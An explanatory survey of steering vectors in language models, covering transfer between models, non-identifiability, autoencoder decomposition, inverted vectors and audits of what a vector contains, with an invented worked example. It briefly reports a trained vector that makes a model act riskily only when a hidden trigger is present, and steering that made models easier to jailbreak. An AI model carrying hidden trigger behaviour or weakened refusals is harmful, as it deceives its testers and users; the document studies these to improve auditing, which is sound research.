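The probes moved to the new model kept 81% to 91% of the above-chance performance of that model's own probes. The steering vectors kept 44% to 93% of the effect of the new model's own vectors, at strengths that disturbed predictions on neutral text equally. The steering vector lost more than the probe in 11 of 12 combinations of models and concept. The gap was wider for a third concept, "unknown", which makes a model decline questions it cannot answer. For that concept, the probes kept 89% to 96% and the steering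 vectors kept 30% to 79%.

Under the criteria Sadeghi and Becker set in advance, nine of the 12 combinations were inconclusive, so this is only a tendency. The maps may also be responsible for part of the loss, since they explained 48% to 70% of the variance in activations on neutral text but only 13% to 47% on the texts about the concepts. Still, the result suggests that confirming a new model encodes truthfulness in the expected direction is not enough to conclude that steering along it will work as before.

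#### Do side effects travel too?

Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, partly answer this question for individual words. For each word, they computed the direction at a given layer that most increases the model's tendency to write that word at the same position or later. These directions come from the model's response to small changes, so they contain no incidental features from contrastive examples.

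Steering towards word s also changes the logits of other words. For word t, the change is approximately proportional to

vₜ · vₛ / ‖vₛ‖

where vₛ and vₜ are the directions for the two words. The angles between the directions therefore predict the side effects. If one model's directions were an exact rotation of another's, all these inner products would be the same, and steering towards "elephant" would raise and lower every other word in the same proportions in both models.

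Language models arrange concepts similarly enough that a rotation can usefully move a steering vector from one model to another. Murphy and Brostow fitted a rotation on 6,000 words and used it to move the directions for 300 other words between language models. The rotation achieved 92% of the steering effect of the best linear map. A similar rotation moved the difference between "elephant" and "dog" from a Llama model trained only on text into the image-processing part of Qwen3-VL, which then identified a photographed dog as an elephant. The match is not exact, and language models from different families averaged 0.78 in their late layers on a scale where 0 means unrelated and 1 means the same arrangement.

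At least some side effects should reappear in the new model, even if the vector contains only the intended word. The calculation applies to small changes in single-word logits, so side effects such as weaker refusals might not follow the same pattern.

A rotation also has an advantage over an unrestricted map when a vector contains more than one feature. It cannot shrink one feature and stretch another within the directions it matches, so the mixture stays the same. In *Atlas-Alignment* (2025), steering vectors moved by a rotation scored 5.6 points below the model's own vectors, on average, on a measure of how well steering worked. Plain linear regression gave weaker and less consistent results.

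### What a successful transfer is evidence for

If a vector still works after being moved to another model, both models probably encode something it contains. The vector is then less likely to have relied on a quirk of the first model or a coincidence in one training run. This evidence is weaker if the conversion was trained on the task, as the projector between RoBERTa and T5 was, because the conversion could have supplied the content that makes the vector work.

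A prompt or vector that works in another model may carry the intended concept, but it could just as well carry an incidental feature, such as length, that the new model also encodes. Similar results in different models are also ambiguous. "Lack" shortened answers in both Gemma and Gemini, and the same datasets tended to be easy to steer in both Llama and Qwen, but features of the word or the datasets could explain these results.

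We can learn even less about a vector from a failed transfer. The Czech vectors worked well enough in their original models, so the map between models probably caused the failure.

Even a vector with known and acceptable side effects needs to be checked again after a move, because its proportions can change. Suppose the vector (1, 0.5) adds half a unit of length for every unit of politeness, and its maker accepts that. A map fitted on web text might keep 90% of the length but only 40% of the politeness. If the new model stores the two features in the same order, the moved vector is (0.4, 0.45). The user notices that the answers are not polite enough and raises α to 2.5, which restores the politeness to 1 but increases the added length to about 1.1, more than twice the original amount.

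The new model may also respond differently to the same content. If its later layers add half a unit of length for every unit of politeness, and the old model's did not, the total rises to about 1.6. Measurements on the old model cannot reveal this link.

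## Different vectors with the same effect, and the limits of taking a vector apart

Two different steering vectors can have the same effect on everything a researcher measures. In that case, successful steering does not show which of the two the researcher has, or what else it contains. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, turn this into a formal argument. For a small strength α, steering with the vector v changes the model's output by approximately

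change in output ≈ αJv

Here J is the *Jacobian*, a table of how much each output changes per unit of change in each number of the activation. If J maps some nonzero vector n to zero, then J(v + n) = Jv, so adding n to the steering vector v doesn't change its effect. The same is true of every multiple of n, so infinitely many vectors have the same effect. The vectors that J maps to zero form its *null space*.

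Suppose an activation has two components and the only output is a politeness score, with J = (1, 0) on one prompt. The vectors (1, 0) and (1, 5) both raise politeness by 1 on that prompt, although the second also contains five units of something else. On a second prompt, where J = (1, 0.2), the first vector still raises politeness by 1, but the second raises it by 1 + 0.2 × 5 = 2. The two vectors would therefore seem interchangeable if tested only on the first prompt.

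How far this carries over to real models depends on what counts as the output. For a single behaviour score, J is a single row, so if an activation has 4,096 numbers, at least 4,095 independent directions leave the score unchanged at small strengths. That needs no experiment. But Venkatesh and Kurapath make the claim about the logits of all tokens. J then has one row for every token in the vocabulary, far more rows than columns, and it need not map anything to zero. They assume that the model's layers are smooth, that the prompts are varied enough and that J is not zero everywhere, and none of this implies a null space. (A further argument in the paper changes the model's weights together with the vector, which they acknowledge is impossible in a frozen model.)

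### Does J map any directions to zero?

In some models, two different steering vectors can have the same effect on every prompt. GPT-2 subtracts the average of an activation's numbers from each number before each layer uses the activation, and again before computing the logits. Adding 5 to every number in a steering vector therefore doesn't change the model's output. But this is true of only one direction among hundreds, and Llama and Qwen models skip the subtraction.

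A direction can affect a model's output even if it contributes almost nothing directly to the logits. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024) finds that the matrix that converts final activations into logits shrinks some directions almost to nothing, and that certain neurons write almost exclusively to those directions. These neurons still affect the output because the model rescales the final activation to a standard size. Adding length in one of those directions therefore shrinks the activation's components in other directions, which makes the model less confident.

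*Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the map from the input to each successive layer has fewer and fewer effective dimensions. This number is calculated by squaring how much the map stretches each direction, then dividing the sum of the squares by the largest square. It can be low even when every direction has an effect. For example, if a map stretches one direction by 10 and 99 others by 1, the result is (100 + 99)/100, or about 2.

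Venkatesh and Kurapath estimate that 86% to 94% of the activation space is invisible. They counted 57 to 63 effective dimensions out of 4,096 in Llama 3.1 8B and 116 to 139 out of 2,048 in Qwen2.5-3B, which would give 93% to 99%. But they counted the directions in which the activations from 200 prompts vary, rather than the directions that affect the output. If each prompt supplies one activation, 200 prompts can vary in at most 199 directions, so at least 90% of Qwen's space would count as invisible under this method whatever J looked like. Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026) prove in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* that a direction with a strong, consistent effect on the output can account for arbitrarily little of the variation in activations. Venkatesh and Kurapath acknowledge that they did not check whether the two kinds of direction coincide.

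### Adding a random vector

In their main experiment, which avoids computing J, they made a steering vector v for each of formality, politeness and humour, added a random vector r at right angles to v, and compared the models' answers to 100 prompts under v and v + r. The trait scores differed by a negligible average of 0.08 standard deviations in Qwen and 0.10 in Llama.

But r on its own also reached 95% to 100% of the efficacy of v. This counts against their explanation, because an invisible vector should do nothing on its own. More likely, the scores, which came from counts of formal or polite words, sentence length and similar features, hardly responded to either vector. If unsteered answers scored 0.50 and answers steered with v scored 0.51, almost any weak vector would reach 98% of v's score.

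A test on the logits supports the same conclusion. Across five traits and both models, adding r to v moved the logits 54% to 105% as far as v itself had. Venkatesh and Kurapath emphasise that adding r to v changed the logits 27% to 53% less than replacing v with a random vector did. But replacing v also removes v's own effect. For formality in Llama, v moved the logits by 119 units and r by 64. If these effects are at right angles, replacing one with the other should move the logits by √(119² + 64²), or about 135 units. The measured distance was 137, so the result can be explained without a null space.

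So the experiments do not show that most of a steering vector has no visible effect on the logits. Still, two vectors can get the same score on a single measure, such as politeness, while changing the text in quite different ways.

### Other prompts and larger strengths

In the toy example, the first prompt gives v₁ and the second gives v₁ + 0.2v₂, so together they determine both numbers. Only directions that J maps to zero on every prompt stay hidden. Venkatesh and Kurapath argue that more prompts would not help because all prompts share the same null space, but they assume the null space is shared without measuring it. They repeated the comparison of v and v + r on new topics and genres, where most differences were small. On the original kind of prompt, the difference reached about 0.7 standard deviations for truthfulness and agreeableness. They attribute this to noisy classifiers, but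 noise also increases the standard deviation they divide by, so it should make the figure smaller.

There is some evidence that J varies a good deal. Ostrow and colleagues computed it for four open models on encyclopedia text, code, mathematics and news, and found that the average J could look quite unlike any individual J. Averaging can also hide an effect. If J is (1, 1) on half of all prompts and (1, −1) on the rest, the average is (1, 0). The second coordinate then seems to have no effect, although changing it changes the output on every prompt.

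Ostrow and colleagues call their measure of this *context coherence*. It is the size of a direction's average effect divided by the average size of its effect. A value of 1 means the direction acts the same way on every prompt. The second number in the example would get 0. They tested the measure only on toy models.

In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) trained a single constant vector to make Gemma 3 12B choose risky options when the prompt contained a trigger and safe options otherwise. With the vector added, the model chose correctly on almost all new prompts of this kind. The vector seems to work by changing which earlier tokens the last token draws information from. A tester who didn't know about the trigger would conclude that the vector only makes the model cautious.

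The approximation αJv can also fail when the strength α is large. Suppose the output is x + 0.1y², where x and y are the two numbers added to the activation. At zero, J is (1, 0), so αJv is the same for (1, 0) and (1, 5). Their actual effects are close at α = 0.1 (0.1 and 0.125) but not at α = 1 (1 and 3.5). People often add steering vectors about as long as the activation itself, so we can't assume the strength is small. Venkatesh and Kurapath found similar formality scores for v and v + r at strengths up to 2, but they used the same kind of score that hardly distinguished v from a random vector.

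### What data would separate the concepts

Venkatesh and Kurapath write that recovering a unique vector requires structural assumptions as well as tests of behaviour. They suggest assuming that the concepts vary independently, that only a few change at a time, or that their effects stay the same across settings. They test none of these assumptions, but Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations*, prove a result for the case where only some concepts change.

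Their data are pairs of texts that differ in several unlabelled concepts and share others. For example, "pretty pink round matte frame" and "ugly grey round metallic frame" differ in appeal, colour and texture but share a shape and an object. For each pair, they subtract one text's activation from the other's. A small network then learns a set of directions that can rebuild these differences, using as few directions as possible for each pair.

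In the toy model, suppose one pair differs by (3, 0), pure politeness, and another by (0, 2), pure length. With separate directions for politeness and length, each difference needs one direction, for a total of two. With the directions (1, 1) and (0, 1), the first difference needs both and the second needs one, for a total of three. The preference for few directions therefore selects the separate concepts. If every pair differed by some multiple of (1, 1), one mixed direction would account for all the differences, and no method could separate politeness from length using these data.

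The proof recovers each concept's direction, up to its length and sign, under four assumptions:

1. The activations encode concepts linearly.
2. The directions of the concepts that vary are linearly independent, so there cannot be more of them than the activation has numbers.
3. The observed changes cover all of these concepts.
4. For any two concepts, some pairs change one and leave the other alone, and the sizes of the changes vary continuously.

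The fourth assumption is the hardest to meet in steering. For example, the data violate it if polite answers are always longer. The theorem also covers only how activations encode concepts, not how later layers respond to them, so it would not rule out a side effect that comes from a link inside the model.

Joshi and colleagues tested the method on Gemma-2-2B, using a score that equals 1 when the learned directions match the known concepts perfectly. On word pairs involving two correlated concepts, where only one concept changed at a time, their method scored 0.90 and an ordinary sparse autoencoder scored 0.58. On a dataset about refusal, the scores were 0.62 and 0.61. The method did much better only on the word pairs, which had been built to suit it. Joshi and colleagues also found that allowing more directions than there were concepts improved steering but made the match with the concepts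 much worse, so accurate steering doesn't prove that a method has separated the concepts.

### The same function, learned five times

Training the same vector several times is a direct way to look for different vectors with the same effect. Wang and colleagues did this with codenames. In one task, a random six-letter codename stands for a numerical function, such as division by four, and the model must predict the function's output. Training adjusts only a vector that the model adds wherever the codename appears. Afterwards, the model can often describe the function in words or code, though it was never trained to do so.

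An obvious way to construct such a vector is to take the average activation on the function's real name, "divide_by_four", and subtract the activation on the codename. This difference vector also works well in early layers. Yet the trained vectors had very low cosine similarity with it, and were no closer to the difference vector for their own function than to those for other functions. When Wang and colleagues trained the vector for one function five times with different random seeds, the results also had low cosine similarity with each other.

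The toy model suggests one reason. Gradient descent changes a vector only in directions that affect the loss. With J = (1, 0) and a target effect of 1, training that starts at (0, 0) ends at (1, 0), while training that starts at (0, 5) ends at (1, 5). The leftover 5 comes from the starting point and never cost anything. Traces of "single" and "accurate" in learned words could survive in the same way. (Common variants of gradient descent do not follow this rule exactly, and a penalty on the vector's length would shrink the leftover.)

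Alternatively, the five vectors could rely on different routes through the later layers, or they could all contain the same small, effective part alongside larger parts that differ by seed. Averaging vectors from many seeds would help distinguish these cases. Averaging would preserve a shared part and shrink the rest, so the average should steer better for its length than any single vector. If the vectors use different routes, the average should not have this advantage.

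### Decomposition with sparse autoencoders

Rather than infer a vector's contents from behaviour, one can try to split the vector into named parts. A sparse autoencoder seems made for this, because many of its features are interpretable. It computes the strength of each feature as

feature strength = max(0, w · a + b)

or a close variant, where a is the activation, w is the feature's list of weights and b is a constant called the bias. It then adds up the features' directions in proportion to their strengths.

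Mayne, Yang and Mahdi (2024), in *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?*, explain why feeding a steering vector into this formula gives misleading results. They decomposed a vector of zeros and a Gemma 2 2B steering vector for corrigibility, the willingness to accept correction.

| Feature | Strength for the corrigibility vector | Strength for the zero vector |
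|---|---|---|
| 4888 | 95.04 | 89.06 |
| 15603 | 36.34 | 35.94 |
| 7589 | 18.89 | 19.80 |
| 2350 | 11.35 | 10.74 |

These four features were among the top five for both vectors, so nearly all of the corrigibility vector's apparent content came from the autoencoder's biases.

The biases cancel a component that ordinary activations contain and steering vectors lack. Suppose w · a is about −86 on almost any text, and the bias is +86 to compensate. An activation with 3 extra units of the feature then gives −83 + 86 = 3, the correct value. A steering vector is a difference between activations, so the −86 cancels out in the subtraction, and the same 3 units give 3 + 86 = 89. Making the vector longer does not restore the missing −86.

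A steering vector can also point away from a feature, but the formula sets any negative strength to zero. Of the features that were active on the corrigibility examples, 51.2% were more active on the negative examples than on the positive ones, so about half of the relevant features may be missing from the decomposition. In some cases, a different feature appears instead. Feature 14004 was active on the negative examples but not on the positive ones, so the vector points away from it. Feature 3517 was rarely active on either set, but its direction is roughly opposite to that of feature 14004 (cosine −0.82), so the autoencoder includes it in the decomposition.

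Mayne and colleagues propose decomposing the positive and negative activations separately, then subtracting the results. The autoencoder would then process only ordinary activations, and a feature could have a negative value after the subtraction. They had not yet tested this, and they note that it could double the autoencoder's errors.

Other methods avoid the biases by searching a fixed set of directions for the combination that best rebuilds the vector. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) does this with one direction per vocabulary token, computed from a Jacobian averaged over many prompts. The combination still allows only positive amounts, though the paper also lists the tokens that the vector most opposes. This decomposition describes what a vector makes the model more likely to say, so it leaves out anything that the average Jacobian maps to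 zero, including components whose strong effects cancel across prompts, like the second number in the example with (1, 1) and (1, −1).

### Denoising with the same features

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Denoising Concept Vectors with Sparse Autoencoders for Improved Language Model Steering*, also apply the autoencoder before the subtraction, but to improve the vector rather than to explain it. They look for features whose strengths differ most between the positive and negative examples relative to their variation within each group. They multiply the strengths of the best k features by a factor m between 10 and 100, rebuild the activations, and compute the steering vector as usual. Since they also add back whatever the autoencoder failed to reconstruct, the new vector works out as

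v′ = v + (m − 1) Σ (difference in average strength of feature j) × (direction of feature j)

where the sum runs over the k chosen features. The original vector is still there in full. The method does not remove noise so much as drown it out.

For vectors made by subtracting averages, the success rate in Llama 3.1 8B rose for all six concepts, by between 2 percentage points for corrigibility (28% to 30%) and 16 for political speech (20% to 36%). Each test used 50 prompts, so a gain of 2 points is one prompt. Zhao and colleagues tried seven values of k and five of m, and choosing the best of these 35 combinations on the same prompts would exaggerate the gains.

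Amplifying other features instead usually made steering worse, which suggests that the chosen features matter. But the method cannot separate the intended concept from an incidental feature that distinguishes the two sides equally well. If every polite answer is longer, for example, the method amplifies length too. The method should help with differences that vary from pair to pair, such as answer letters balanced across the two sides, but not with systematic ones.

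### Vectors that detect a concept but suppress it

Even with a correct list of a vector's contents, we would not know what the vector does. Torop, Masoomi and Dy (2026), in *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors*, computed steering vectors for the outputs of individual attention heads. Some of these vectors detect a concept very well, meaning that texts showing the concept lie further along them, yet adding them makes the model show the concept less. The clearest example is a vector for seeking wealth in Qwen 2.5 14B. 97% of the time, a text that shows the concept scores higher along this vector than one that does not, but the model became steadily less inclined towards wealth as the vector was added more strongly.

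These *inverted steering vectors* differ from the anti-steerable questions that Tan and colleagues found, because an inverted vector's average effect over all questions has the wrong sign. Torop and colleagues found inverted vectors in all 15 combinations of three models and five concepts. They looked for the three strongest cases in each combination, so the result does not show how common such vectors are.

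This can happen because the examples determine v, the later layers determine the Jacobian J, and Jv can have either sign. For instance, a head might encode that an option is greedy, and later layers might use that signal to make the option less likely. Adding the head's vector would then produce restraint rather than greed. This is a guess, but it fits measurements by Torop and colleagues. When they added an inverted vector to one head, later heads that detect the concept tended to respond as if it were absent.

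They turned this response into a test that, like the forecast of side effects, needs no generated text. The test compares how the later heads' activations change as the steering strength varies. The sign of the result correctly classified 81% of 90 selected vectors as inverted or regular. They then applied the test to Inference-Time Intervention, an established method that steers the heads whose vectors best detect a concept. Reversing the vectors that the test classified as inverted improved the results in 27 of 30 experiments.

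The unsteered Gemma 3 12B scored 0.71 on truthfulness. The ordinary method left the score at 0.71 when it was meant to raise it, and raised it to 0.75 when it was meant to lower it. Reversing the marked vectors corrected both failures, raising the score to 0.82 and lowering it to 0.65.

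## How to check a learned vector before using it for control

Successful steering does not show what a vector contains, so users often also compare the vector with random ones of the same length (a random-direction control). In *SteerCheck*, Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) studied how much this comparison can show and built a stricter audit around it.

### Why it is easy to beat random vectors

In a space with thousands of dimensions, a random vector is nearly at right angles to any direction chosen in advance, so it has almost no component along the directions for the intended concept, answer length, or a push towards the word "No". A vector that encodes only length would therefore beat random vectors on any score that length affects. Beating random vectors shows that a vector's direction matters, but doesn't show that it represents the intended concept.

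Equal length doesn't make the comparison fair either, because a model may react strongly to a short vector in one direction and barely react to a long one in another. Luo and colleagues instead adjust every vector until it disturbs unrelated text by the same amount:

κ = average over neutral prompts of KL(unsteered probabilities ‖ steered probabilities)

Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is 0 when steering leaves the next-token probabilities unchanged and grows as they change. Luo and colleagues set the strength of each vector so that κ lies between 0.09 and 0.11, without looking at the behaviour score. *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering* (2026) uses the same kind of matching to compare steering methods.

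The main experiment tests a mean-difference vector meant to reduce sycophancy in Qwen3-14B. The vector raised the score, a difference in logits, by an average of 4.23 over 128 questions. None of 320 random vectors raised it as much, so the vector passes the usual control.

The random vectors also raised the score, by 1.12 on average, about a quarter of the steering vector's effect. If the model responded linearly, random vectors would lower the score as often as they raised it, and the average would be close to zero. Part of the steering vector's effect therefore seems to come from disturbing the model in any direction, perhaps because this makes its sycophantic answers less probable.

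### Alignment leakage

A harder comparison uses vectors built from the same examples. For each pair i, let dᵢ be the positive activation minus the negative one. Luo and colleagues toss a coin for every pair to decide whether to reverse its difference, then take the average:

v_flipped = (1/n) Σ εᵢ dᵢ, where each εᵢ is +1 or −1

Tossing a coin for each pair to decide whether to swap its two examples should remove the concept, which otherwise points the same way in every pair, and keep everything else about the examples and the calculation the same.

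Randomly flipping the signs of the pairs before averaging doesn't completely remove the concept. Suppose each of 100 pairs contains one unit of the concept and one unit of something unrelated that points in a new direction each time. In the ordinary average, the concept stays at 1 and the unrelated part shrinks to about 0.1. With random signs, both shrink to about 0.1. The flipped vector is therefore much smaller than the original, but the audit scales it up until it disturbs the model as much as the original does. Its cosine with the original vector is typically about 0.7 in size and can be positive or negative.

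Luo and colleagues call this *alignment leakage*. More pairs do not reduce it, because both parts shrink at the same rate. They estimate the typical size of the cosine in advance as

A = (root mean square of dᵢ · u) / (root mean square length of dᵢ)

where u is the steering vector scaled to length 1. In the example, A is 1/√2, or about 0.71. In the Qwen experiment A was 0.61, and the measured value was 0.58.

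The table compares the three kinds of vector that Luo and colleagues tested, with 320 of each. The second kind is a random combination of the eight directions along which the activations vary most.

| Comparison vectors | Typical size of cosine with the steering vector | Score change that 5% of them exceed | Number that beat the steering vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| random | 0.01 | 2.35 | 0 |
| random within eight main directions | 0.34 | 3.84 | 0 |
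| same examples, random signs | 0.58 | 4.12 | 4 |

The four vectors that beat the steering vector all had cosines above 0.80 with it, so they were nearly copies of it. Counting these four, the p-value is (1 + 4)/(1 + 320), or 0.016, so the steering vector fails the 0.01 threshold that Luo and colleagues set in advance. They keep this verdict but point out that the test partly compares the vector with itself. They recommend publishing A and the cosines next to any such result.

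Across all 960 comparison vectors, those with a cosine of about 0.30 to the steering vector produced 73% of its effect, and those with a cosine of about 0.49 produced 85%. A vector more than 70 degrees away can therefore steer nearly three quarters as well, so you can't infer much about a vector's exact direction from a strong effect. The steering vector had a cosine of only 0.15 with the direction that raises the score fastest. These figures come from one behaviour at one layer of one model.

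The audit also has a condition for the questions on which a vector does worst. The sycophancy vector failed this condition because it moved the score by at least 1.5 in the wrong direction on seven of the 128 questions. Some vectors pass the whole audit. One that makes a model continue English text in French passed in both Qwen3-14B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite, and one against toxic language passed in DeepSeek but not in Qwen. The audit assumes that the two sides of each pair are interchangeable apart from the concept, and all three passes disappear if one allows for a slight violation of that assumption.

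### Correcting the user or opposing the user

The most informative test of what the vector contains needs no comparison vectors. Luo and colleagues wrote two prompts for each of 64 facts, one in which the user is wrong and one in which the user is right. A vector against sycophancy should help the model correct the user who is wrong without making it contradict the user who is right.

In tests of two models with two kinds of score, the vector raised the score for correcting wrong users in all four cases. This is the figure a paper on sycophancy would normally report. In three of the four cases, the vector also lowered the score for agreeing with users who were right. It seems to have made the models oppose the user in general.

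The training examples could explain this. Luo and colleagues mention that the positive answers in their examples always begin with "No" and the negative ones with "Yes". A vector that mainly promoted "No" would make the model contradict users whether they were wrong or right. Rewording half of the questions so that resisting the user requires a "Yes" could expose this feature, which random signs cannot do because it is present in every pair.

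Whether the vector appeared to work depended on the measurement. DeepSeek had failed on both scores, but when three people rated its freely written answers, it stated the correct fact to users who were wrong 17 percentage points more often with the vector, and did no worse with users who were right. Qwen had passed on one of the scores but improved by less than 2 points in the human ratings, which could be chance. An automatic judge's ratings matched the human ratings too poorly to settle the matter.

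### A gender vector in a credit audit

An incidental feature can do more harm when people use a vector to measure something. *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (Cyberey, Ji and Evans, 2026) uses steering to test whether a model's decisions depend on gender or race. In one task, the model predicts "Good" or "Bad" credit from a loan applicant's profile.

1. Compute a gender vector from sentences unrelated to credit.
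2. Set the applicant's gender to "unknown", and remove whatever the activation already contains along the gender vector.
3. Add λ times the vector, with λ running from −1 (masculine) to 1 (feminine).
4. Fit a straight line to the predicted probability of "Bad". Its slope is the model's *sensitivity* to gender.

Across 1,000 German loan applicants, the slope for Llama 3.1 8B was −5.1 percentage points, so a more feminine activation lowered the predicted risk. Writing "female" instead of "male" in the profile lowered that risk by only 0.7 points. Cyberey and colleagues conclude that tests based on text alone can miss much of a model's bias.

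This conclusion depends on what the vector contains. For small steps, the sensitivity is the inner product of the vector with ∇f, the list of how fast the prediction changes with each number in the activation. If the vector is the sum of gender g and an incidental feature i, then

sensitivity = ∇f · g + ∇f · i

Suppose the sentences about women mention carefulness more often, and the vector contains half a unit of carefulness. A model that ignores gender but lowers the predicted risk by 10 points per unit of carefulness would get a sensitivity of −5, and the auditor would report gender bias. If the model also raised the predicted risk by 5 points for women, the two effects would cancel and the auditor would report no bias.

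The worry is realistic, because ChatGPT wrote the sentences to reflect common gender stereotypes. Cyberey and colleagues want the vector to include such associations, since a model can discriminate through them. Including them is reasonable if the model itself makes them when given someone's gender, but not if they exist only in the sentences.

The first of three checks is to compute a second gender vector from human-written texts. For Llama, this vector gave −4.8, close to the original figure. For Ministral 8B, the two vectors gave −2.4 and −0.9, although their cosine similarity was 0.89. For race and criminal convictions in Saul-7B, a model for legal work, two vectors gave 19.7 and 4.6. This gap arose partly because the vectors came from different layers and had different scales. In both tasks, the two vectors showed the same direction of bias, but not always a similar size.

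The second check replaces the vector with first names. It is the strongest of the three because it doesn't depend on what the vector contains. When Cyberey and colleagues used only the most strongly gendered names, Llama's predictions differed by −4.3 points, near the vector's estimate. The difference shrank to −1.3 points when they included slightly less gendered names. Names also differ in the age and origin they suggest, so they don't measure gender alone either.

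The third check tests whether steering changes how much other facts, such as credit history, affect the predictions. Steering changed the share of the variance in predictions that each fact explains by at most 0.01, which the paper takes as evidence that the vector isolates gender. But this check would miss the carefulness in the example above, because a feature that raised every applicant's risk by 5 points would leave all the variances unchanged.

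### A check in seven steps

The sequence below combines methods from many papers. None of them proposes the full sequence, and its overall reliability is unknown. The right-hand column lists the causes of unwanted change that each step can reveal.

| Step | What it can reveal |
|---|---|
| 1. Inspect the examples for imbalances | incidental features that someone thinks to look for |
| 2. Retrain with new seeds and samples | coincidences in the sample, traces of the starting point |
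| 3. Test on other formats and labels | a format or label in the vector, or a model that responds unevenly |
| 4. Compare with vectors built the same way for other concepts | incidental features that come from the procedure |
| 5. Obtain a description and plug it in | unexpected features, and some links inside the model |
| 6. Measure many other behaviours at several strengths | side effects from any cause, and excessive strength |
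| 7. Repeat on every new model | links and sensitivities that the old model did not have |

Suppose a company wants shorter answers from its assistant. It has a language model write a concise and an ordinary answer to each of 200 general-knowledge questions, and computes a steering vector from them. At strength 1 the vector cuts the average answer by 40%. *All figures for this imagined vector are invented for illustration.*

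The company first counts how many answers open with a friendly sentence. It finds that 90% of the ordinary answers do, compared with 5% of the concise ones, so it deletes these openings and recomputes the vector. There is good evidence that such imbalances matter. In *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026) drew about 90% of their examples from a single topic, and the resulting vector had a cosine of 0.85 with the direction of that topic. The imbalance added an unwanted effect and also weakened the intended one, lowering the steering score from 0.57 to 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 2.

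For the second step, the company writes five new sets of 200 questions and computes a vector from each. The average cosine between the vectors is 0.95, so chance features of any one set contribute little. *CircuitSteer* (2026) reports similar agreement for real vectors in Gemma-2-2B, with cosines between two samples of 0.90 for toxicity and 0.97 for sycophancy. But both samples came from the same pools of examples, so an imbalance in the pools would have affected both vectors. The company has the same problem as long as one language model writes all its answers. To check a soft prompt or learned word, the company would also have to vary the starting embedding.

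The next step is to test the vector on emails, explanations of code and step-by-step instructions, none of which appeared among the examples. The vector shortens answers by about 40% in each case, but it also turns numbered instructions into paragraphs, which lowers the share of answers with a list from 50% to 30%. For a vector that favours one of two answers, this step would also include swapping the labels, testing whether the vector transfers across rules, and comparing pairs in which one user is right and the other is wrong.

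To find out why the concise vector reduces lists, the company uses the same questions and writer to build vectors for formal, cheerful and sceptical answers, and matches their strengths by κ. On average, these vectors reduce the share of lists by 15 points, compared with 20 for the concise vector, so most of the loss seems to come from the procedure. Perhaps the writer uses fewer lists whenever it follows a style instruction. When the company subtracts the average of the three vectors from the concise one, the resulting vector reduces lists by only 6 points. Vectors for other concepts share the features of the procedure without containing the concept being tested, so they complement the sign-flipped vectors of Luo and colleagues.

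A vector for one concept may perform about as well as a vector for another concept at the latter's main task. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) finds that vectors for roles such as "skeptic" reduce sycophancy about as well as a dedicated vector, although their cosine similarities with it are below 0.17. Because several concepts can lead to the same behaviour, reducing sycophancy is weak evidence that a vector contains the concept "not sycophantic". The result doesn't show that the dedicated vector is impure.

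The fifth step is to look for features nobody has thought of. Hiramatsu and colleagues train a sparse autoencoder on differences between positive and negative activations, use it to split steering vectors into separate directions, and steer with each direction to learn what it does. Training on differences should avoid the problem that Mayne and colleagues found with autoencoders trained on ordinary activations. In the imagined case, one direction shortens answers and another makes them sound certain, so the company writes the description "Answer briefly and with confidence" and runs a plug-in test.

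It also tries the instruction "Answer briefly", which contains nothing from the examples. Both instructions cut the length by 40%. The model admits uncertainty in 60% of answers to doubtful questions without steering, 54% with "Answer briefly", 45% with the full description, and 44% with the vector. The first 6 points of the drop probably reflect a link between brevity and confidence, or the lack of room to admit uncertainty in a short answer. The other 10 points suggest that the vector also encodes confidence. The split is rough because an instruction and a vector act on the model in different ways.

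Sixth, the company measures dozens of other behaviours at several strengths. Three of them appear here.

| Strength | Reduction in length | Admits uncertainty | Includes a needed safety warning | Incoherent answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 60% | 80% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 20% | 52% | 75% | 0% |
| 1 | 40% | 44% | 70% | 1% |
| 2 | 65% | 28% | 58% | 14% |

Uncertainty and warnings fall steadily as the vector's length increases, as expected from an incidental feature or a link inside the model. Incoherence appears only at strength 2, so it probably comes from excessive strength. A real vector for nervousness in *PERSONA* shows the first pattern, a steady change. As its strength rose from 0 to 1 to 2, the nervousness score rose from 13 to 46 to 97, and the carelessness score from 3 to 11 to 18.

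A forecast of side effects can help choose which behaviours to measure, but it cannot replace the measurements. The company should also repeat the most important measurements with prompts designed to make the model misbehave. In *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, Goyal and Daumé (2026) steered models to stop refusing harmless requests, such as how to make a realistic prop knife for a play. The models kept their general abilities and still largely refused harmful requests, but they became much easier to *jailbreak*, meaning that prompts designed to get around their refusals worked more often. This happened even with vectors built to preserve refusal of harmful requests. None of the twelve earlier methods and benchmarks that Goyal and Daumé reviewed had tested for this kind of failure.

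The last step comes when the company changes its model. It rebuilds the vector from the same examples and again gets answers that are 40% shorter, but now only 50% include a needed warning, compared with 80% without steering. Luo and colleagues found larger differences between models when they built a vector from the same new examples in each of three models. The vector raised the score for resisting false claims in Qwen3-14B, had no reliable effect in DeepSeek-V2-Lite, and lowered the score in Gemma 3 27B.

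The company should not use its vector yet. It can rewrite the examples so that both sides express the same amount of doubt, then go back to the second step. If warnings still disappear, it could try a repair or steer less strongly.

### Making vectors orthogonal

A common repair is to make the steering vector *orthogonal* (at right angles) to the direction of the unwanted feature. If the first coordinate of v = (1, 0.5) represents politeness and the second represents length, removing the component along the length direction (0, 1) leaves (1, 0), which represents only politeness.

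Removing an unwanted direction from the vector works when the user knows that direction. In the experiment with one dominant topic, Xenos and colleagues removed the topic's direction, and the score recovered from 0.31 to 0.58. Their own method, which doesn't need topic labels, keeps directions in which examples of the target concept vary widely and examples of other concepts do not. It brought the score back up to 0.54. But this method can't distinguish the concept from a feature that only the target examples have, such as a fixed opening phrase.

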